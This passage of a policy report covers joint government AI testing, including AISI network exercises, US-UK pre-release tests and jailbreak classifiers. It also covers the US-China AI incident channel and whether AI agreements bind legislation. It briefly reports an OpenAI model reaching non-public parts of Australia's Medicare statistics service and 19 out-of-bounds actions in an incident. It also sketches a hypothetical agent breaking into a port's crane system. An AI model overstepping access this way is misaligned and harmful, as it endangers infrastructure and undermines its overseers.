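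Automated grading was worse than in the previous round. Singapore used two AI graders this time and, having learned from that round, kept their verdicts off the sheets that human graders filled in. The AI graders disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. That is not much better than a rule that failed every run, which would have disagreed about 35% of the time, since the human graders failed roughly 65% of all runs.

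Many disagreements between people and the graders were about agents that started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed these agents because they had started the task, but the graders often passed them because they hadn't finished it. One grader recorded that an agent had begun a task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. People also found some cases hard to judge, and disagreed over questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

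Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) returned to data leaks that happen without an attacker and ran a joint test devoted to them. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, they wanted more realistic tasks and tools than those in the 2025 exercise.

### Broken hacking tests

Britain led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking skills. The agents had to find a hidden string of text in each of 40 difficult tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from InterCode. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first made sure their basic setups were consistent, then each changed different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyze the results.

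In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, while the other solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting the testers changed. Removing a tool made little difference because the agents usually found another way to run the same commands. Doubling each agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) hardly helped either. The better model often reached the limit by repeating itself, while the weaker one tended to give up.

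Some attempts failed for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of the better model's failures and 40% of the weaker one's. Most of these tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have exaggerated the difference between the models. Such faults can also make a model look less capable than it is, which is a more serious error than overestimating it for a government worried about cyberattacks.

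The published advice mixes up two models. In the detailed results, the better model, Model E, did worse as testers raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F barely changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and AISI's online summary repeats the error. Since both models are anonymous, this probably misled nobody about a real product, but none of the nine participants corrected it before publication.

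### Who does the work

Nine members took part in the agent exercise, counting the EU as one. The exercise's report doesn't list the United States among them. However, the testers used an American version of Cybench, and a later Singaporean summary mentions nine partners, which would include the United States. If the United States didn't take part, that gives some support to the claim in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that it had withdrawn from joint testing.

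Members didn't have equal roles in the exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated and graded the Kiswahili material, and helped analyze the hacking results. Its institute was one of four outside the lead that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, and the only one of the four that didn't run any models. Automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Network depended most on human reviewers in languages that few of its members speak.

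This division of labor is efficient and spares a small institute the cost of computing power. But an institute that only grades answers doesn't learn to run an evaluation itself and can't easily check the lead institute's work.

### British and American tests of named models

Britain and the United States have gone further together, testing models from named companies before release. They began with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October 2024. The two countries' AI safety institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), although US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the testing joint. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and the institutes gave Anthropic their findings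 before the launch. They published results on 19 November, but for biology they released only the American ones.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the findings on biology and safeguards revealed "significant shortcomings". The safeguard results depended partly on an automated grader, and an appendix to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explains how the American institute developed it. This disclosure is useful because such graders did badly in some of the Network's tests.

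The institutes then tested a version of o1, an OpenAI model released on 5 December 2024. Their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers biology, hacking, and software and AI development. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

By 2025 the work had become more continuous. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models' release. Testing a defense during development is more likely to change the product than testing a finished model a few weeks before launch.

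In 2026, both governments tested the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch, and their institutes assessed Kimi K3 together. The Straits Times reported in October that American developers can again give Britain early access to new models. That permission doesn't require the two institutes to test anything together.

### What the joint work added

The pilot is the best argument for joint testing. A score of 89.9% in school math was believable, and Singapore would have had little reason to question it if two other institutes hadn't tested the same model. When the results disagreed, the institutes compared code and logs and corrected the error within weeks. If they had published separate reports months apart, using different software, readers would probably have had to guess which institute was right.

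The other clear gain from joint testing was language expertise. No single institute could have judged responses in Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu, and the reviewers found errors that the automated scores did not show.

The later exercises did less to check results independently, because one institute usually ran the models for everyone. Another fault in Singapore's software could have affected nearly all the languages at once, though the repeat runs by Japan and Australia were a partial safeguard. The British and American institutes ran different tests on Claude, so they tested more between them, but neither could confirm the other's score. Different tests can still loosely support each other, because if both find the same safeguard weak, a quirk of one test is an unlikely explanation.

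It is also hard to say how much of the benefit required an international agreement. Any two competent teams could have found Singapore's error, but the Network gave the teams a reason to test the same model in the same weeks and show each other their code, which rival companies seldom do.

### Did any of it change a release?

Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards because of what the two institutes found, so at least some of this testing changed a product. But no developer appears to have said publicly that a joint government test made it delay or cancel a release. The Network's exercises could hardly have delayed or cancelled one, since they mostly used models whose weights anyone could already download.

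The tests may have had an effect despite the lack of evidence. If a company fixes a problem quietly and launches on time, outsiders see no sign of the fix. Describing it may help attackers, especially if other models have the same weakness. Developers also test their own models and hire outside experts, so even a candid company might struggle to say which warning led to a fix.

Commercial and political incentives also discourage publishing alarming results. Developers have reason to advertise that they cooperated with government testers, but little reason to publicize anything alarming the testers found. The institutes, in turn, depend on those developers for access to the next model. The Network kept the models in its agent tests anonymous, which probably made the exercise easier to publish but prevents anyone from checking whether later versions improved.

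The institutes could disclose more about their tests without publishing any jailbreaks. For each pre-release test, they could state when they received the model, when they reported their findings, how serious the worst finding was, whether the developer changed anything, and whether they retested the model. After a few years of such records, outsiders could see whether developers fix the problems that testers report, and whether testers get enough time to report them while developers can still act.

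## The AI dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China

China is outside the Network, so American and Chinese officials have to discuss dangerous AI directly. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up an incident channel through which each can warn the other of a serious event involving an AI model. Neither government has announced that its testers will get access to the other country's unreleased models.

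### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on their country's technology, and neither side announced a second round. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

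Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. They discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Fudan University (2026) was more optimistic, writing that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. Before the visit, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

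Unofficial contacts continued over the summer. About 40 Chinese and American officials, academics and business figures met in Beijing on 25 August and called for more exchanges on AI and other subjects, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

The official talks resumed in New York on 20 September, as part of an eighth round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) quotes Bessent calling the meeting "very successful". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as the countries' first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Attaching AI to trade helps because the trade negotiators already meet often,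 but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and the participants are not specialists in testing models.

Four days later Xi was at the White House. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so Trump was at best partly right about China's position. His account of his own government's position was also incomplete, because Bessent had spent the previous weekend working on an incident channel. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted the same gap between Trump's public remarks and his officials' work.

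### Two texts and two names

Both governments published accounts of the summit on 26 September, Beijing time. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its three sentences on AI. China's foreign ministry issued a one-page account that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described as "light on details".

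The table compares China's text with what the American side has announced, including the agenda that Bessent set out in November.

| Subject | United States | China's September text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Discuss risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
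| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents"; Bessent adds that alerts should be swift | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Evaluating models before release | Exchange best practice (Bessent) | Not listed |
| Human control | Exchange best practice (Bessent) | Not listed |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry kept using "AI". The difference is probably branding, since Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has told his agencies to replace it. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. A Chinese official who read the American text in that sense could conclude that an ordinary coding agent breaking into a hospital's network is not an "SI incident". A one-sentence definition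 would remove the ambiguity, but neither government has published one.

### The agenda for November

Bessent described the American agenda in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share "best practices" on testing advanced models before launch and on keeping people in charge of the technology. He also wanted a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

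China's public summary did not include pre-release checks or human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China may not object to either, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control and a short summary leaves out a lot. But only Bessent has said publicly that the talks would cover testing, so nobody can hold China to discussing it.

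A Chinese version of the agenda appeared in early October. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account that had spoken to someone close to the Chinese negotiators. The post named three possible subjects. The two sides could agree on how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and with what consequences if it fails to do so. They could also place AI in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

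This plan for the incident channel is more demanding than anything Bessent has described, because it would come close to creating a duty to report incidents rather than just a phone line. It doesn't mention testing models before release, the subject on which the American institutes have the most to offer and the most to lose. An unofficial post is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept, but it suggests that Chinese officials have noticed the same gaps in the September text as outside critics have.

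### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control AI and would not allow such regulation.

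China's account, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), omits guardrails, the dialogue and the incident channel. In it, Xi calls on both countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

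On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave a broad version of the agreement, covering "any military decisions", and a narrower one, under which no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The narrower version would exclude many decisions, such as a drone's choice of a single target. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

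The evidence for the "minimum guardrails" is Trump's description of a conversation. China's readout doesn't confirm them, and Bessent mentioned the military pledge instead when he listed the trip's achievements for CNBC. It would be a mistake to treat the guardrails as an agreed commitment until one of the governments publishes some wording. The military pledge has slightly better support, although only one side has reported it. A cabinet member described it in some detail, and it resembles both Xi's remark about human control and the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons.

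### Did the November dialogue take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. According to EconoTimes, they had not given a date for one as of 17 November. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the dialogue as set for November.

The two governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting itself as the AI talks they had promised. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" meant the leaders' November meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. On that reading, the White House kept its promise when Trump and Xi discussed AI at a meeting that also covered tariffs, Taiwan and Iran. The meeting fits China's text less well, because that text promised a dialogue specifically about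 AI.

Officials may also have met without announcing it. According to the public record, the leaders discussed AI in November, but no one has confirmed a working session on Bessent's agenda or said that the incident channel is operating. This silence matters more for an incident channel than for a research agreement, because the people who might have to use the channel need to know it exists.

### One incident, five undefined steps

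In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. In a worse, hypothetical case, a developer in California finds on a Saturday night that an agent it was testing has broken into the system that schedules cranes at a port near Shanghai. The engineers shut the agent down within an hour, but by then the cranes have stopped and Chinese investigators can see that the commands came from American servers.

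Somebody must first decide whether an incident is serious enough for a warning. An AI agent that stops cranes probably meets that standard, but it is less clear whether one that only reads some files does. If every event of the second kind triggers an alert, officials may soon stop reading the alerts, since AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of its tests in the July incident alone. If only physical damage triggers an alert, the warning will come after the damage has occurred. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify.

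The developer learns of an incident before any government does, but the channel runs between governments. The September texts don't specify how or how quickly the company's report would reach Washington, or which department would pass it on. The Treasury negotiated the arrangement, the institute that tests models belongs to the Commerce Department, and an intrusion into a foreign port would also concern the intelligence agencies.

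Open models make incident reporting harder. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve "its" models. If a criminal in Brazil downloads a Chinese model, alters it and uses it to attack an American bank, China's government may not know about the attack.

The officials investigating the port would need the warning most. He Lifeng led the talks for China, but a vice premier for trade is unlikely to be watching for cyber incidents on a Sunday. If the warning goes to the foreign ministry and waits until Monday, the investigators will spend a day assuming the worst.

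In a minimal message, the United States might say that a model under test reached the port's system by accident, that the developer has stopped it, and that the US government did not order it. This would reveal little, but China would have to take it on trust, and a government that had attacked the port could send the same message. A fuller message would include the times, the servers involved and the software flaw that the model used. The port's engineers need those details for their repairs, but Chinese intelligence could also learn from them what the American model can do and how to break into other systems with the same flaw.

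China might acknowledge a US message about an AI incident, ask questions, share its own logs, or do nothing. Nothing the two governments have published requires China to reply or to delay retaliation while they compare evidence. A communication line also doesn't guarantee an answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

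According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country may mistake a technical accident for an attack if the two lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. LaRoche pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and others have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone".

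The Cold War comparison is useful mainly because those arrangements became more specific. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk a war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. AI incidents are more varied than nuclear accidents and harder to recognize, so negotiators would need a list of cases instead of a single trigger. They could begin with a model that gains unauthorized access to infrastructure in the other country, and add cases as they learn more.

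At the September summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. An AI incident could easily look military at first, and officials would then need to know which of the two lines to use. A rule that staff on either line pass AI alerts to the other would be a sensible precaution.

### Which safety work rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses research areas by whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. It finds verification and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation than evaluations and infrastructure.

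Verification means checking what another party is doing with AI without taking its word for it. A country might want to confirm that a foreign data center is not training a larger model than its owner has declared. Research on verification methods does little to make anyone's models more capable. Both sides also need to understand a verification tool before they will trust it, so its design has to be open to both. Using the tool carries more risk, because it may require access to the data center, where an inspector could learn things unrelated to the inspection.

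Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a developer follows when a model behaves dangerously. Two countries can compare protocols without exchanging models, datasets or code.

Evaluations carry more risk because a good test of a dangerous ability contains knowledge about that ability. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more infectious, testers need questions written by people who know how to do it. The testers' elicitation techniques and results are also sensitive.

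If two rivals run their tests on a common platform, each has to worry that the other has hidden a backdoor in it or can monitor what passes through it. A platform good enough for large-scale safety research may also be useful for building better models.

The 2026 agenda only partly fits these findings. The incident channel is a protocol, and the classification of risks in the Chinese post would be one too. Testing before release falls in the harder category, yet Bessent listed it first when he described what the two sides would exchange. The agenda does not include verification, although proposals for both evaluation and verification had come up at the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before the Washington summit.

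Leaving verification out makes sense for now because, apart from the pledge about military decisions, the two countries have made almost no promises to verify. Verification will become much more urgent if the "minimum guardrails" are ever given any content. But the methods take years to develop, and governments that wait for an agreement before starting the research may be unable to enforce what they agreed.

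The plan to discuss testing is also less reckless than the study's ranking might suggest, because Bessent promised an exchange of "best practices", some of which are harmless to share. Chinese testers can already read the Network's public guidance on confidence intervals, held-back questions and checking automatic graders, so discussing it with American testers would reveal nothing new. It would also give Chinese developers less reason to dismiss results such as the Kimi K3 assessment.

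Sharing test results, or how testers got around a model's refusals, is much riskier than sharing measurement methods. American officials could share only methods that are already public or that they would be willing to publish, and withhold dangerous test questions, jailbreaks and elicitation techniques. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, but he warned that distrust between the governments could hold it back.

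### Leaks, cover and the case for talking

The two governments have reason to talk even if they don't trust each other. An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, and a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate before anyone has read the logs. That mistake would hurt both countries, whichever is ahead in AI. Regular meetings between officials also help when the leaders aren't getting along. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level engagement and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

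One objection is that talks leak technical know-how. Anyone who believes the White House's accusation of industrial-scale theft will not want American testers explaining their methods to Chinese officials. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The objection is strong against joint tests of dangerous capabilities but weak against an incident channel, because a useful first alert needs only a few lines and the sender decides how much more to include.

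The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that talks can give political cover to governments that do not intend to restrain anything. Trump could point to "minimum guardrails" in an interview on the same day he ruled out strong regulation. Xi could present China as the responsible power by calling for human control, without placing any burden on Chinese developers. A voter who heard about a dialogue, a hotline and a pledge might reasonably conclude that the two countries were managing the danger, even though they had not yet said publicly who would answer the hotline.

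One way to judge the talks is by what they produce, which is fairly easy to do for the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. By then their officials could name a contact on each side, agree on a first short list of reportable incidents and exchange a practice alert on a weekend. None of these steps would reveal anything about a model. If officials can't manage even these, the critics who see the dialogue as cover will have the stronger case.

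## Whether the agreements limit what a country can legislate

Hardly any of the agreements legally limit what a country can legislate, because hardly any would let another country treat a new AI law as a breach of a binding promise. They could still limit legislation politically. Trump ruled out strong regulation on the same day that he welcomed "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, and critics suspect that the testing agreements serve a similar purpose, because a government with an institute and several memorandums can appear to be acting on AI safety without passing a law.

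### When an agreement is binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so even a "memorandum" can be a treaty. It is one if the governments meant to take on legal duties, which judges infer from the wording and the circumstances. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make a binding agreement.

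Governments that want to avoid such a result choose their words carefully. In the US–UK technology memorandum of September 2025, "participants" reach "understandings" about what they "intend" to do, and the memorandum "becomes operative", whereas the "parties" to a treaty typically "agree" that they "shall" act, and the treaty "enters into force". The text published by the White House also states that it creates no legally binding obligations. The two governments have published only a summary of their 2024 memorandum on testing, but the summary repeatedly uses "intend", which suggests that this memorandum isn't binding either.

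If Parliament required developers to submit frontier models to AISI 30 days before selling them in Britain, the law would not breach either document. The US government might object and end its cooperation with AISI, but it could end that cooperation even without such a law.

Even a binding treaty would not stop Parliament or Congress from passing a law that conflicts with it. British courts apply an Act of Parliament even when it conflicts with a treaty, and Congress can override an earlier treaty with a later statute. The other country could still demand compensation or retaliate.

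### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Legal force | Testing or risk assessment | Who has joined | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | None | Asks companies for mandatory testing before release | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Published 21 September 2026; open to others |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | None | A common evaluation framework and independent evaluation | Nine countries and nine companies | Signed 9 November 2026 |
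| UK–US memorandum on testing | Apparently none | At least one joint test | UK, US | Signed April 2024; joint work continued in July 2026 |
| US–UK technology deal | None | Best practice in measurement | UK, US | Suspended December 2025; talks have partly resumed |
| US–Japan technology deal | Memorandum, normally non-binding | Best practice in measurement | Japan, US | Signed October 2025 |
| US–South Korea technology deal | Memorandum, normally non-binding | Less specific than a duty to test | South Korea, US | Signed October 2025 |
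| AI Opportunity Partnership | None | None | 35 countries and regions | Signed June 2026 |
| US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement | Binding | None, but restricts demands for source code | Canada, Mexico, US | Took effect in 2020 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | Risk management, with testing where appropriate | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Not in force in October 2026 |

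Finland and Norway led the Call for Control. Britain, the United States and China are not among the signatories listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

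The Call is addressed partly to companies, which it asks to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It does not ask parliaments to make the testing mandatory. A company could adopt a strict rule for itself and drop it a year later. The Call also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such an institution might restrict what countries can legislate, but it would need its own treaty first.

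Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns against dangerous AI, welcomed the week's calls for coordination but wanted something enforceable. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to license AI systems before development and before release, and to make companies liable for harm. These are all domestic regulations, and nothing in the Call would prevent them.

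Britain did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, along with Canada, France, Japan and five other countries. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed too. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluation and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. This assumes that the authorities have standards to enforce, so a signatory that legislates would be acting on the declaration. There would be no penalty for doing nothing, beyond embarrassment.

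### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, produced the only treaty in the table that deals mainly with AI. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

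A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it usually doesn't have to carry the treaty out yet. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe. The only ratification so far is from the EU, which is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. If the last one arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

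Its requirements would then push countries toward regulation, and countries can always adopt stricter rules than it requires. Article 16 obliges governments to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include requiring tests, "where appropriate", before a system is first used and after it changes significantly.

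The convention also lets countries do rather little. It calls for testing "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to each government, and it doesn't require them to cover activities that protect their national security. A government might well use that exception for the work on weapons and hacking that AISI and CAISI do. Each country also chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU will use its AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Britain could choose Ukraine's wording and argue that its existing laws are enough, so ratification wouldn't necessarily require an AI bill.

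### Trade rules that protect source code

Trade agreements are the most likely source of a real legal limit, because they are binding and governments can enforce them by withdrawing trade benefits. Several recent ones protect source code. Technology companies feared that a government would demand their code as a condition of entering its market and then pass it to local competitors. Project DISCO, which argues for the technology industry, calls for source-code protection in a US–UK agreement too, citing Britain's agreement with Ukraine and the US agreement with Canada and Mexico as models.

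Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada agreement bars governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The rule applies to software whose owners are from another member country, and it also covers algorithms expressed in the code. Regulators and courts can still obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it from unauthorized disclosure. The agreement also lets a country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

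The rule protects American developers in Canada, but it would not block a Canadian law that barred companies from selling a new frontier model until Canada's AI safety institute had evaluated it. The evaluation would not involve reading source code. Testers would send the model prompts and tasks through an interface and study what it did, and the developer could switch off the safeguards if the testers wanted them off.

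A demand for the model's weights would be harder to judge. Nobody writes weights as instructions, so the rule most naturally reads as not covering them. A developer could reply that the weights are useless without the code that runs them, or that together they amount to a protected algorithm. Negotiators finished the agreement in 2018, before governments tested frontier models, and its wording could support either position.

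The rule becomes a serious obstacle if Canada wants inspectors to read the training code, or the code of a filter that blocks jailbreaks, for every model before its release. Canada could call each review a "specific" examination, but the developer's lawyers would answer that an exception for every product on the market would nullify the rule. Canada might then invoke essential security, an argument that is more convincing for a model that can hack into power stations than for one that writes advertisements. If a trade panel still ruled against Canada, the United States could suspend some trade benefits until Canada changed the law.

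Irion, Dorobantu and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* that these provisions complicate audits of AI systems, and they recommend that Britain remove or revise them. Their concern is sound for audits that depend on code, but it applies much less to the evaluations that the institutes run today, which mostly examine a model's behavior. That could change as models get better at recognizing tests. Inspectors who can no longer trust a model's behavior may want to examine how the developer trained it, which would require the material that the trade rules protect.

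### What Washington asks for in its technology deals

The US–UK technology deal contains no promise to refrain from regulating AI. Its aims include both "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and the partnership between AISI and CAISI, and it gives the institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The introduction praises the "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes" that both countries already have. American officials could cite this language to object to a British testing law, but British officials could reply that the deal places cooperation "within the framework of applicable national legislation", which Parliament is free to change.

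The Japanese deal, which refocused the two institutes' partnership on measurement and adoption, similarly links testing to light regulation. Lutnick's instruction to CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign rules makes that link more directly than either deal does.

In December 2025 the United States suspended its tech deal with Britain out of frustration with British trade barriers, including rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Talks resumed in February 2026, but the deal had been only partly revived by late October, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). The two governments still disagreed over online safety rules and Britain's 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies.

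The Japanese deal seems to have had an easier start. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, issued the month Washington suspended the British deal, says that a recently signed science and technology memorandum has added momentum to cooperation. There is less public record of the South Korean deal since its signing in October 2025.

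The suspension of the British deal helps show whether Washington would use testing as leverage in the trade dispute, because the deal also covered the testing partnership. Washington could have told CAISI to stop working with AISI, but the two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven months after the suspension. When the White House did interfere with British testing, in September 2026, it gave security as the reason and didn't mention British regulation.

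### The AI Opportunity Partnership

The United States made its most direct statement about regulation in June 2026, at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Governments of 35 countries and regions signed a joint statement there, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). The joint statement is separate from the Pax Silica Declaration on supply chains, which had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

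In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They don't mention strict regulation, AI safety institutes or government testing. A country could require tests before release and reasonably argue that investors prefer a market where models don't cause serious harm, such as cyberattacks on hospitals. The statement's wording is milder than two descriptions of it. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies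 over strict regulation.

Such statements bind countries only loosely. Japan signed this one in June and the Paris Declaration, with its strict compliance and government oversight, in November. An earlier bilateral version between the United States and India was apparently more ambitious. In February 2026 the two countries rejected the "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulatory systems, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*.

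American officials have since tried to make signatures count for more. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter warning the 35 signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). The letter concerned China, not testing laws, and Reuters couldn't establish when Washington would send it. But it suggests that the US government may treat a non-binding text as a test of loyalty. Kazakhstan, which had prompted the letter by joining both camps, signed the Call for Control the following month.

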